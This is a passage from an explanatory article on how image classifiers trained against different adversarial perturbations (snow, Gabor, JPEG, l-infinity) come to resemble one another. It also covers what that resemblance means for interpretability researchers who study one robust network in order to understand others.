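Surprisingly, the snow network was most similar to the Gabor network, although simulated snowfall and patterned noise look nothing alike to a person. Both networks are very unlike the standard one in the last layer, so they are not similar merely because both stayed close to it. Both attacks add structured patterns to the image, such as streaks or stripes, and learning to ignore such patterns might have similar effects on a network, though this is a guess. The comparison covers only one network for each attack, at the default strength.

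Networks trained against different attacks were generally more alike at low training strengths. At high strengths, even the JPEG and ℓ2 networks diverged, particularly in their deeper layers. Stronger attacks restrict what a network can learn, but different attacks restrict it in different ways, so stronger training can make networks less alike. This conflicts with the simplest version of the idea that tighter constraints make networks more similar.

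For the ℓ∞ and JPEG networks, increasing both training strengths together mostly preserved the pattern of similarity between layers, while changing only one disrupted it. For the ℓ∞ and Gabor networks, the pattern depended much more on the strength of the ℓ∞ training. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to choose strengths when training one network to resist several attacks. Similar representations don't guarantee that joint training will work, but they could help narrow down the combinations to try.

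### Generalising from one robust network

The modified hypothesis appeals to interpretability researchers, who try to find out what features a network has learned and how it uses them. This takes a lot of work for each network. If all robust networks for a task were alike, studying one in detail would be enough to understand the others.

The evidence suggests that a feature found in the last hidden layer of one robust convolutional network will probably have a counterpart in another with a different architecture, if both were trained on the same data with the same method and a similar budget. Balogh and Jelasity's stitching experiments support this, since they could join two robust networks at any depth with a linear layer without losing robustness. But the second network may not use the feature to make the same prediction, and a network trained with MART, or against snow perturbations, may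 not have it at all.

The asymmetry matters because most networks in use are standard ones. A feature from a robust network has a fair chance of also being present in a standard network, but studying the robust network won't reveal the fragile features that the standard one also relies on, which may explain its mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues raise a related concern that extremely robust networks might be even more alike, but would lose so much accuracy that they would no longer be comparable to the networks people use.

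Adversarial training may not be the only way to find common features. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with varied architectures and training tasks, and found that the networks share a set of dimensions for representing natural images. Interpretability researchers might therefore do better to pick out the shared dimensions of standard networks than to study a robust network in their place.

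A researcher can check whether a finding carries over by inverting images for the network under study, running them through a second network, and seeing whether it responds to the same features. The second network should differ in training method as well as architecture, because robust networks have proved least similar when their training methods differ.
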